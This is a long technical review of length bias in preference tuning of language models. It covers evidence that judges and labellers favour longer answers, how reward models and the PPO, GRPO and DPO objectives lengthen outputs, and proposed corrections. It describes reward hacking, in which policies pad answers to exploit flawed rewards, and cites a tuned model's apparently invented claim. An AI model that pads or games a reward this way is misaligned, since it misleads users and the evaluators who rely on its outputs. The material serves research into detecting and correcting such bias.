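where each λᵢ is the share of the variation among the vectors that lies along one independent direction, and the shares sum to 1. If the vectors all lie along one direction, H is zero. The more evenly they spread over many directions, the higher it gets. Pasting the same text in three times adds tokens but hardly any new directions, so information mass stays about the same.

Hu and colleagues had a GPT-4 model from November 2023 answer 805 instructions and judge those answers against its own usual ones, which have a win rate of 50% by definition. In one experiment they kept information mass roughly constant and varied desirability. Answers repeated three times had a win rate below 50%. Biased, illogical, inconsistent and toxic answers were far below it, as were long answers full of broad, unrelated details. When the prompt asked for relevance or sound logic, the win rate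 rose above 50%.

In another experiment they varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the concise answers had a win rate of 16% and the detailed ones 65.8%. With a panel of 25 people who work with language models, the rates were 10.8% and 61.6%. If anything, the people favoured concise answers less than GPT-4 did, so the preference for detail can't be peculiar to GPT-4.

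The team also asked GPT-4 to answer within set word ranges for a benchmark that compares answers of similar length. GPT-4's usual answers average 364 words.

| Requested length (words) | Average length (words) | Information mass per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
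| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Up to about 700 words, information mass and win rate rise together. In the longest group of answers, information mass still rises but the win rate falls. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to a loss of desirability, for example through inconsistency. This is plausible, but it conflicts with their definition of desirability as independent of length. If desirability can drop whenever an answer gets too long, the split between desirability and information mass can fit any pattern of win rates and no longer predicts when more text will help.

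Entropy also can't distinguish information that the reader needs from information that they don't. Adding a paragraph on rip currents to a cycling forecast should raise its information mass much as adding one on the wind would, because both are new. In a similar example from Hu and colleagues, one answer to a question about whether a tweet was offensive was several hundred words long. GPT-4 preferred it to a much shorter answer, but people chose the shorter one.

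Extra information takes time to read, but side-by-side comparison hides much of this drawback from raters. A 708-word answer takes about three minutes to read, and a 364-word answer about a minute and a half. A rater who reads both spends about four and a half minutes whichever one they choose, so they have only to judge whether the extra paragraphs contained anything good. A user who gets only one answer spends more time reading whenever that answer is longer. Even a careful rater who is never fooled by padding could therefore favour answers that are too long for users.

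Not every preference for detail is suspect. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF (2025)* proposes a way to remove length bias but leaves open whether human preferences should be independent of length. It notes that for summaries and open-ended questions, people tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that some users explicitly ask for detailed answers.

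### More confidence in the same answers

A preference for length could also come from a mistaken belief that longer answers are more likely to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 179 people. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and others were trivia. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini.

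The team began each explanation with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and followed it with a long rationale, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34, while the version without a rationale had about nine. Different participants saw the same question with different versions, so any effect of length couldn't come from long explanations accompanying easier questions.

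Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short explanations, and least confident in those with no explanation. Longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this with AUC, the chance that a person gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78.

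This is the clearest evidence that length misleads people. The experimenters chose the length, so it did not indicate whether an answer was right, yet it still influenced participants. In ordinary use, length could mislead people even more because, as noted earlier, models' verbose replies to short-answer questions were less accurate than their concise ones.

Most participants in the experiment had no expertise in the academic subjects, and an expert might have used the longer rationale to spot an error. Participants also judged whether an answer was correct rather than which of two answers they preferred. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that if people prefer detailed explanations, RLHF will teach models to write them, and users will then trust the answers more than they should. The experiment didn't test whether this happens, but it shows how a labeller could pick the longer answer in good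 faith and be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues also cite a similar result from peer review, where readers found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the information was the same.

### Separating mistakes from good reasons

Some of these preferences are errors by any standard. Picking a wrong solution because it is wordier or shorter is a mistake, and so is trusting an answer more because its explanation is long. The preferences of Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro when judging padded text were probably errors too, if the padding was as empty as Soumik intended.

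In other cases the longer answer is better. Judges were right to prefer a full answer to the same answer cut off partway through. A user who asks for a detailed account is also not biased for preferring one to a single paragraph.

Most of the data developers train on lies between these cases. Scale AI's 67%, the slightly longer answers in preference datasets and the 61.6% that Hu and colleagues' panel gave to detailed answers all come from pairs in which length and content vary together. Each figure could reflect both useful detail and misplaced trust, while leaving out the extra effort of reading a longer answer. No statistical adjustment for length can separate these effects, because subtracting the effect of length also subtracts the value of whatever the extra words contained.

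An experiment could help determine whether favouring longer answers is a bias. Editors could take ordinary answers, delete everything they think readers don't need, and randomly give each user either the original or the edited version. Researchers would measure how well and how quickly each group completed its task, then show everyone both versions and ask which they preferred. If users did just as well with the edited answers but still preferred the originals, their preference would be an error. If they did worse, the editors would have cut something useful.

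## How reward models make outputs longer

Developers can train a model on a preference for longer answers without first deciding whether that preference is a mistake. Even a preference too slight to notice in the labels can make the model's answers much longer.

### How a 53% preference adds 144 tokens

Suppose that a reference model's answers to a prompt have a mean length of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60, and that the lengths follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The reward rises by 0.002 for each extra token, and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is 0.05. If two answers differ by 60 tokens and are otherwise equally good, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer one a winning chance of

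σ(0.002 · 60) = σ(0.12) = 53%

It would take about a thousand comparisons to tell a labeller with this preference from one who ignores length.

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(R/β). Here R/β rises by 0.002/0.05 = 0.04 per token, so the distribution of lengths L becomes

π*(L) ∝ exp(−(L − 200)² / (2 · 60²)) · exp(0.04 · L)

Completing the square turns this into another normal distribution, with the same standard deviation and a mean of

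200 + 0.04 · 60² = 344 tokens

The average answer is now 72% longer, up from 200 tokens to 344, and fewer than 1% of the reference model's answers are that long. Labellers only slightly prefer the extra length, choosing a 344-token answer over a 200-token one in σ(0.288) = 57% of comparisons.

The small β causes most of the increase in length. When two answers differ in length by 60 tokens, the odds that a labeller chooses the longer one are 1.13 to 1, but the policy's odds of writing it rise by a factor of 11.

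The result holds only if everything else that affects the reward is unrelated to length, and if the reward keeps rising at the same rate even at lengths that labellers rarely saw, with no token limit in the way. The relevant standard deviation is the spread in length among answers to the same prompt, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. If it were 30 tokens instead of 60, the increase would be 36 tokens, and if it were 120, the increase would be 576. Training must also reach the optimum. Real runs stop earlier, and part of the change they make is to other features that the reward favours. The figure of 344 tokens is therefore the length that training pushes answers toward, not a forecast for any particular run.

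If β is zero, the formula has no optimum, and length can grow until something else limits it. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a summarization task, where PPO with β at zero produced summaries more than four times as long as with β at 0.05. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time.

### How much of the early gains came from length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how much of PPO's reward gain came from length. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets:

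- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons, made by people, of long answers to general questions.
- Stack has technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites. The preferred answer in each of its 100,000 pairs is the one with more upvotes.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in conversations. A language model wrote both replies, with a prompt that asked for a good one or a bad one.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
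|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To calculate the fourth row, the team sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after PPO. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. If PPO only lengthened answers, a 150-token answer would score the same before and after, and this gain would be zero, as it nearly was on WebGPT.

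The 2% figure is imprecise because few WebGPT answers from before PPO were as long as those from after it, which left little to compare in most buckets. Stack had the same problem. The team therefore repeated the runs with β three times as large, which kept WebGPT answers much closer to their original length. The share of the gain unrelated to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the limit of 256 tokens, which left less room to raise the reward by making them longer.

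These shares describe reward, and a longer answer may deserve its higher reward. On a WebGPT question about which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate, the model picked paper cups and plastic cups before PPO. Afterwards it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, with a long explanation. On a question about why adults don't roll out of bed, the model originally credited muscle memory in 29 words. After PPO it used about 175 words, including the claim that adults "remain upright while sleeping", a warning that falling out of bed can hurt, and the conclusion that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

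### A reward that only counts tokens

The team then removed the reward model from the process. They ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length T:

R(L) = 1 − |L/T − 1|

On WebGPT, with a target of 156 tokens, the resulting model beat the model it started from 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with a real reward model. With only 500 questions, a gap this small could easily be due to chance, and the results on the other two datasets were equally close. A win rate of 58% is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has learned anything about quality beyond length.

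The simulated annotators' preferences depended on more than length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, the longest-of-eight answers were also longer than those of the length-trained model, but they won 52% of comparisons and the length-trained model won 64%.

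The formula for the best policy doesn't predict this difference. A reward that depends only on length changes how often each length occurs, but not the relative probabilities of answers of the same length. Longest-of-eight selection does much the same, so PPO must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the divergence penalty explains it. Repetitive filler would take the policy far from the reference model, so adding description is the least penalized way to write more. Consistent with this, removing the penalty made the length-trained model's answers longer but lowered its win rate to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

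### Attempts to stop the lengthening

Singhal and colleagues tried seven changes to the training process. Four affect PPO:

- Tripling β to 0.12 holds the policy closer to the reference model.
- Rescaling subtracts a running average from the rewards and divides them by their standard deviation.
- A length penalty adds (1 − L/N) standard deviations to the reward, where N is the starting model's average length. Answers longer than N lose reward.
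- Skipping replaces overlong answers in each batch with other answers, so that PPO never learns from them.

The other three affect the reward model's training data:

- Balancing drops pairs until longer answers win as often as shorter ones at each difference in length.
- Mismatching adds pairs in which the losing answer to a question beats a winning answer to a different question. This teaches the reward model to check relevance.
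- Truncation keeps roughly half of the pairs, those on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

The table gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO, so 50% means equally good.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Larger β | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
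| Rescaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Skipping | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Balancing | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatching | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Truncation | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

Direct measures against length caused all four failures, in which the reward didn't rise during training. This suggests that PPO had trouble finding a way to raise the reward other than making outputs longer.

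None of the changes worked on every dataset. On WebGPT, rescaling and mismatching cut about 100 tokens from the average answer and roughly tied with standard PPO, so the annotators evidently saw little value in those tokens. On Stack, balancing produced answers that were shorter than the starting model's and beat standard PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, where the original replies averaged only 59 tokens, every change that made answers shorter than standard PPO's also lost to it. Some of the added length there may have been useful, or the annotators may have had the same bias toward length as the reward model.

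According to the formula, tripling β should cut the increase in length to a third. On WebGPT, tripling β cut the increase by more than that, from 130 tokens to 20, but on RLCD the increase rose slightly, from 35 to 38. Runs that stop before reaching the optimum won't necessarily follow the formula closely.

### Why the reward models learned length

Labellers' preference for longer answers does not fully explain why reward models favour length. The preference was small, with the longer answer winning 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. If it were the whole cause, WebGPT's reward model should have the weakest correlation between reward and length, but it had the strongest. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

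To find out why, the team tracked how far the preferred answer's score exceeded the other's in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the reward model never learned to predict the choice. When the difference was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, whether or not people had preferred it. The reward model seems to have failed to learn what explained most human choices and instead learned the one easy pattern, that longer answers tend to win.

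This also explains why balancing reduced accuracy so sharply on WebGPT. It removed the correlation with length, but the reward model then predicted only 52.6% of held-out choices, down from 61.5% and barely above chance. On RLCD, balancing left a correlation of 0.62. Mismatching halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy. A larger, 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate than the original.

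Another experiment suggests that the reward, not PPO, caused the longer answers. The team trained a reward model on judgements of which answer was less harmful, where a short refusal often wins. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO didn't lengthen answers when it used this reward.

Shen and colleagues addressed the same fault by training a large and a small reward model to predict the labellers' choices jointly. They added random noise to the small model's input, which obscures the meaning but still lets the model pick up crude features such as length. The large model can then learn the rest. PPO uses only the large model. PPO lengthened the answers of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, by 34% with an ordinary reward model and by 14% with the new one. Human evaluators gave the new version a 57% win rate over ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win, but they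 judged only a small sample. Researchers have since developed many similar corrections.

### How newer reward models treat length

The results from 2023 don't describe today's reward models well. *One Bias After Another*, from March 2026, compares DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, with four newer ones, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. In the maths test from the previous section, wrong solutions average 184 words, correct ones 171, and verbose rewrites of the correct ones 477. The first two columns of figures show how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to the wrong one. The third shows the results of the verbose test after the study's proposed correction.

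| Reward model | Concise and correct | Verbose and correct | Verbose, after correction | Correlation with length, mixed prompts | Correlation with length, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
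| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they are about equally long, so its 83.7% score comes almost entirely from length. All four newer models, not only AllenAI-Llama-8B, do worse when the correct solution is verbose. The study attributes this to their training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, and calls the result an overcorrection. Some of the drop may be justified, because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the verbose versions and a good reward model might mark down any errors it introduced. But verbosity alone is hard to defend as a reason to prefer an incorrect solution to a correct one.

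Every model gave higher rewards to longer answers on the varied prompts and answers of RewardBench 2 (the fourth column of figures), so the newer models do not favour short answers in general. Like the judges discussed earlier, reward models can penalise padding and still favour long ordinary answers.

That column also overstates the pressure on a policy, because it mixes prompts. If some kinds of request tend to get answers that are both long and good, reward and length will be correlated even if the reward model ignores length. In training, only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. The last column gives the correlation within prompts, using 64 answers to each of 512 general instructions. These correlations run from −0.06 to 0.17, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the models writing the answers differ,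 but the correlation between reward and length has probably weakened a great deal.

Even a weak correlation between reward and length can have a large effect on output length, depending on β, the scale of the rewards and how long training continues. In the example with 344 tokens, if the rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.002 · 60 = 0.12, close to the 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

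### Removing length from inside a reward model

The correction in *One Bias After Another* needs no retraining. A reward model first turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the vector h, from which its last layer computes the score. The researchers average h over verbose correct solutions and over concise correct solutions. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents verbosity. They then delete the part of h that lies along p:

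h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the last layer is linear, with weights w, the score changes by −(p · h)(w · p). Here p · h measures how strongly the reward model represents the answer as verbose, and w · p measures how much verbosity raises the score. Verbose answers lose points if the model rewards verbosity (w · p > 0) and gain points if it penalizes verbosity (w · p < 0), so the same operation can correct a bias in either direction.

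The method mostly worked on the maths problems. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to roughly chance, as expected if it had been relying on length. AllenAI-Llama-8B recovered 19 of the 25 points it had lost, while Skywork-Llama-8B barely changed. The newer models' accuracy on concise solutions stayed about the same. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

On ordinary answers to mixed prompts, the correction cut DeBERTa's correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44. The study treats the increase as the expected result of undoing an overcorrection, but it is unhelpful to a developer who wants shorter answers. A direction learned from padded maths solutions may not represent what makes a chat answer too long.

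The researchers therefore built a new direction for general instructions from the longest and shortest answers to the same prompts, and tested it with best-of-64 selection. The average size of the same-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. After an adjustment for length, a judge preferred the answers chosen by the corrected reward model for four of the five models, but AllenAI-Llama-8B's got worse. On maths, the average accuracy of the selected solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points for any of the newer models. The researchers didn't train policies on the corrected rewards, so the study doesn't show how much shorter those policies' answers would be.

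### When the optimizer adds length

In the 344-token example, the optimizer works perfectly but the reward is flawed. An optimizer can also lengthen outputs when the reward is accurate, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found for GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They studied training on maths problems, where a program, rather than a reward model, gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

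GRPO scores each answer against its group's average, and the result is the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

It then averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so every token in answer i has a weight of Aᵢ / |yᵢ|, where Aᵢ is the answer's advantage and |yᵢ| is its number of tokens. In a group of two correct and two wrong answers, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Each token then has a weight of −0.01 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer wrong answer only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, the same division favours shorter ones, because each of their tokens gets more credit.

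The net effect on length depends on how often the model fails. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes that hard questions lead to more wrong answers, which increases length until the model can solve most of the questions. In experiments for *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model that learned from both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one that learned only from correct answers.

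Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and drops the division by the standard deviation. When they compared it with GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers grew longer as the reward rose under both methods. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. The comparison affects how such runs should be interpreted, because many researchers had taken growing length as a sign that a model was learning to reason. However, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO makes the updates noisier.

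Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that GRPO's length bias has little effect because correct and wrong answers usually balance well enough. They found a stronger bias in the opposite direction in GSPO, a related method that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. With common settings, GSPO discards more of the wrong answers than of the correct ones, so the preference for short correct answers dominates. Starting from the same model, with the same data and reward, GRPO lengthened the outputs and GSPO shortened them, so the reward can't explain the difference. Multiplying each answer's loss by its length removed GSPO's bias. On one model, this raised the average output from 6,757 tokens to 11,014 and accuracy on a set of competition problems from 76.7% to 83.6%. Most of those tokens are reasoning, which can be useful even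 at a length that would be verbose in an answer.

The same team also showed that even a reward with no flaws can change output length. Under GSPO, outputs got shorter when the model trained on one dataset but longer when the team added harder maths problems, which take more steps to solve.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by length as in GRPO in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. One was TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues used in their 2023 experiments, so the division may have caused some of the lengthening they observed. The division is unlikely to have been the main cause, because the same setup did not lengthen answers when the reward was for harmlessness.

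*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, still recommends Dr. GRPO for runs in which length gradually rises but accuracy doesn't. That sign is less useful in preference tuning, where no program checks the answers and a biased reward rises along with length. A developer can separate the optimizer's effect from the reward's by repeating the run with the loss divided by a constant instead of the answer's length. Any growth that disappears came from the optimizer. If the answers still get longer, the reward is probably the cause, although DPO can produce a similar drift without a separate reward model.

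## How direct preference optimization changes length

Direct preference optimization learns from a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same prompt x. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

This is the penalty used to train a reward model, with r in place of the reward model's score. Researchers call r the implicit reward. r is positive if the policy π gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model π_ref, and negative if π gives it a lower one.

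The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum over tokens:

r(x, y) = β · Σₜ log(π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

A long answer can therefore get a large reward from small changes in each token's probability. With β = 0.1, a reward of 1 requires the logarithms to add up to 10. Each token has to become about 22% more likely in an answer of 50 tokens, but only about 2% more likely in an answer of 500.

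However, the sum over token log-probabilities can push the policy toward shorter answers as well as longer ones. Each update raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x) with the same weight, σ(−m), where m is the margin r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so m is 0 and the weight is 0.5 for every pair, whatever the lengths. An answer of 150 tokens contains 149 points at which the writer continued and one at which it stopped. If it is preferred to an answer of 100 tokens, the update encourages continuing at 149 points and discourages it at 99, a net push of 50 toward writing more. If it is rejected, the net push is 50 toward writing less. By this count, DPO does not inherently favor either length, but if preferred answers are longer or shorter on average than rejected ones, it steadily pushes the policy in the same direction.

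### Outputs twice as long as the data

In early 2024, Park and colleagues found the doubling in length described earlier when they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data. Preferred answers in that data averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a small difference given that lengths had a standard deviation of about 74. Smaller values of β made the outputs longer still. With β at 0.1, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, but length kept rising.

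Park and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the policy wrote. Training covers only the dataset, so it doesn't correct the implicit reward when it overvalues answers longer than any the labellers compared.

But part of that correlation would appear in almost any tuned policy. When a policy writes an answer, the log ratio of each token is positive on average, because that average is the KL divergence at that point in the text. These averages add up as the answer gets longer, even if training changed only the policy's spelling. Output lengths are therefore better evidence of exploitation than the regression is.

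The same caution applies to a follow-up by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They ran a similar regression on Pythia models of three sizes and found that length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. Length also explained more when training kept the policy close to the reference model. They suggest that a policy with little room to change relies on the simplest features of the data, such as length.

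### A length penalty inside the loss

Park and colleagues' remedy starts from the RLHF objective and charges the policy α for each token, where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer:

E[R(x, y)] − α · E[|y|] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best policy has the same form as before, with R − α|y| in place of R:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((R(x, y) − α|y|) / β)

Solving for R gives β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + α|y|, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves the loss

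−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

The length penalty enters with a plus sign because R is the reward behind the labellers' choices, and α|y| is the part of that reward that the method attributes to length. If the longer answer won, length accounts for some of the win, so the policy has less to learn from the pair.

If α = 0.01 and the policy has not yet moved from the reference model, a pair of answers with 150 and 100 tokens has weight σ(−0.5) = 0.38 when the longer answer was preferred and σ(0.5) = 0.62 when the shorter one was. In plain DPO the weight is 0.50 either way. With α = 0.01, the pushes toward longer and shorter answers cancel when labellers prefer the longer answer in 62% of such pairs. If they prefer it less often, the loss pushes toward shorter answers. Choosing α therefore amounts to guessing how strongly labellers favour length.

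The penalty brought lengths close to those of the fine-tuned starting model. To measure quality at matched length, Park and colleagues compared penalized runs at a small β with plain runs at a β of 0.5, which had kept answers short by staying near the reference model. With GPT-4 as judge, the penalized runs had higher win rates, by close to 20% on dialogue and close to 15% on summaries of Reddit posts. When β was the same in both runs, adding the penalty changed the win rate by no more than chance could explain. The gains therefore show that a penalty is a better way to get short answers than a large β, but not that it improves on plain DPO when length is free to vary.

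The evidence is also narrow, with one small model, two datasets and 256 test prompts per dataset. In an extra experiment with another small model, Phi-2, the penalty cut the average answer only from 276 to 269 tokens and left the model's benchmark score almost unchanged.

A length penalty can shorten a DPO model's answers without making them accurate, as one published example suggests. A user moving house asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul truck. The starting model answers "No." The plain DPO model answers yes and no, suggests buying a manual on Amazon, and ends with a remark about plastic packaging. The model trained with the length penalty answers in two sentences that renters need a licence and at least two and a half years of driving experience. GPT-4 rated that reply best, but the experience requirement appears to be invented.

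Later results are less favourable. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the penalty to summarization, the policy still got worse as it moved further from the reference model, and the penalty may have made this decline steeper. *Every FLOP Counts*, a 2025 report on training the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, found that the penalty shortened outputs but brought no overall improvement, and that plain DPO did better, especially in mathematics and coding. Hard problems often need long solutions, and the penalty reduces the weight of pairs in which a long, correct solution beat a short, wrong one.

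### Whether the data or the loss is responsible

Park and colleagues trace the problem to a small bias in the data that DPO exaggerates. Others argue that the loss itself favours length. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, start from how the loss responds to changes in the two answers' probabilities. The size of its response to the preferred answer's probability, divided by that to the rejected answer's, is

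π(y_l|x) / π(y_w|x)

Longer answers have far lower probabilities than shorter ones. If every token has a probability of one half, a 150-token answer is 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times less likely than a 100-token answer. Liu, Bai and colleagues conclude that DPO concentrates on raising the longer answer's probability when that answer is preferred, and that when it is rejected, DPO lowers its probability but does little to raise the shorter answer's.

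The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Training changes the model's parameters, and a parameter change that doubles a tiny probability moves it by only a tiny amount, which exactly offsets the loss's steep response to that probability. The loss responds equally strongly to the log probabilities of both answers, with the shared weight σ(−m). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) repeats the claim of an imbalance and states it for logarithms, where it is false. Its simpler argument, that DPO encourages verbosity if preferred answers are systematically longer, is sound, but it attributes the verbosity to the data.

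*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that the loss itself contributes to length bias. The researchers drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 pairs with ratings from GPT-4. The preferred answer was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each subset, once with plain DPO and once with their own method, SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from both answers by randomly sampling tokens from the longer one.

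| Training pairs | Plain DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The figures are average scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, common sense, knowledge and truthfulness. The model scored 49.7 before this training. Plain DPO on the pairs with shorter winners made it much worse, and its score for following explicit instructions fell from 37% to 6%. SamPO did no such damage with the same pairs, so the data alone can't explain the collapse, and summing over unequal numbers of tokens matters too. Because the harm came from a push toward short answers, the result fits the view that the sum amplifies whichever direction the data favour, rather than the view that it has a built-in bias toward long answers.

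That view doesn't easily explain why DPO on UltraFeedback often lengthens outputs a good deal, since Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, describe the difference in length between the dataset's preferred and rejected answers as almost unbiased. Either a very small bias is enough or something else contributes, and work from 2025 hasn't settled which. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) argues that the loss is at fault. It compares the loss on 1,000 pairs and finds that DPO prioritizes pairs with a longer preferred answer. Its proposed fix gives later tokens progressively less weight, which reduces the imbalance and limits length. A judge preferred the resulting model to one trained with plain DPO in 69% of comparisons on one benchmark and 67% on another. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) mentions both explanations without testing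 one against the other.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) takes the opposite position and calls DPO "inherently length-normalized". This is partly right, because long texts are improbable under any model and dividing by the reference model's probability cancels that effect, but it doesn't change the number of terms in the sum. The study trained with a variant of DPO that divides by length, and set β to 5. For an answer of 100 tokens, that is equivalent to a β of 0.05 on the sum. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is more exact in saying that DPO implicitly assigns every answer a length of one, however many tokens it has, and that most later methods inherited this by keeping the sum inside the logistic function.

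The starting model and the set-up details also matter. Three teams applied DPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on preferences, and measured length on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. Lu and colleagues found almost no change (421 tokens before and 422 after). Liu, Bai and colleagues, who also trained on UltraFeedback, found an increase from 326 to 393. The SimPO team had the model write new answers to the UltraFeedback prompts, and length fell by 3%.

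### Averaging over tokens

SimPO removes the sum. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and use the average log probability per token as the reward:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y|x)

The loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − γ), where γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should win. An answer no longer gains from having many tokens. In the earlier example, the preferred answer of 150 tokens now adds 149/150 to the push toward continuing, and the rejected answer of 100 tokens subtracts 99/100. The net push is almost zero, whichever answer is preferred.

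Averaging log probability over tokens creates an incentive to add predictable text, which raises the average. If 50 tokens have an average log probability of −1, adding 20 stock tokens with an average of −0.3 raises the overall average to −0.8. With no reference model in the loss, only the training pairs and a low learning rate keep the policy from drifting toward such text. Meng and colleagues did not see this happen in well-tuned runs but accept that it could.

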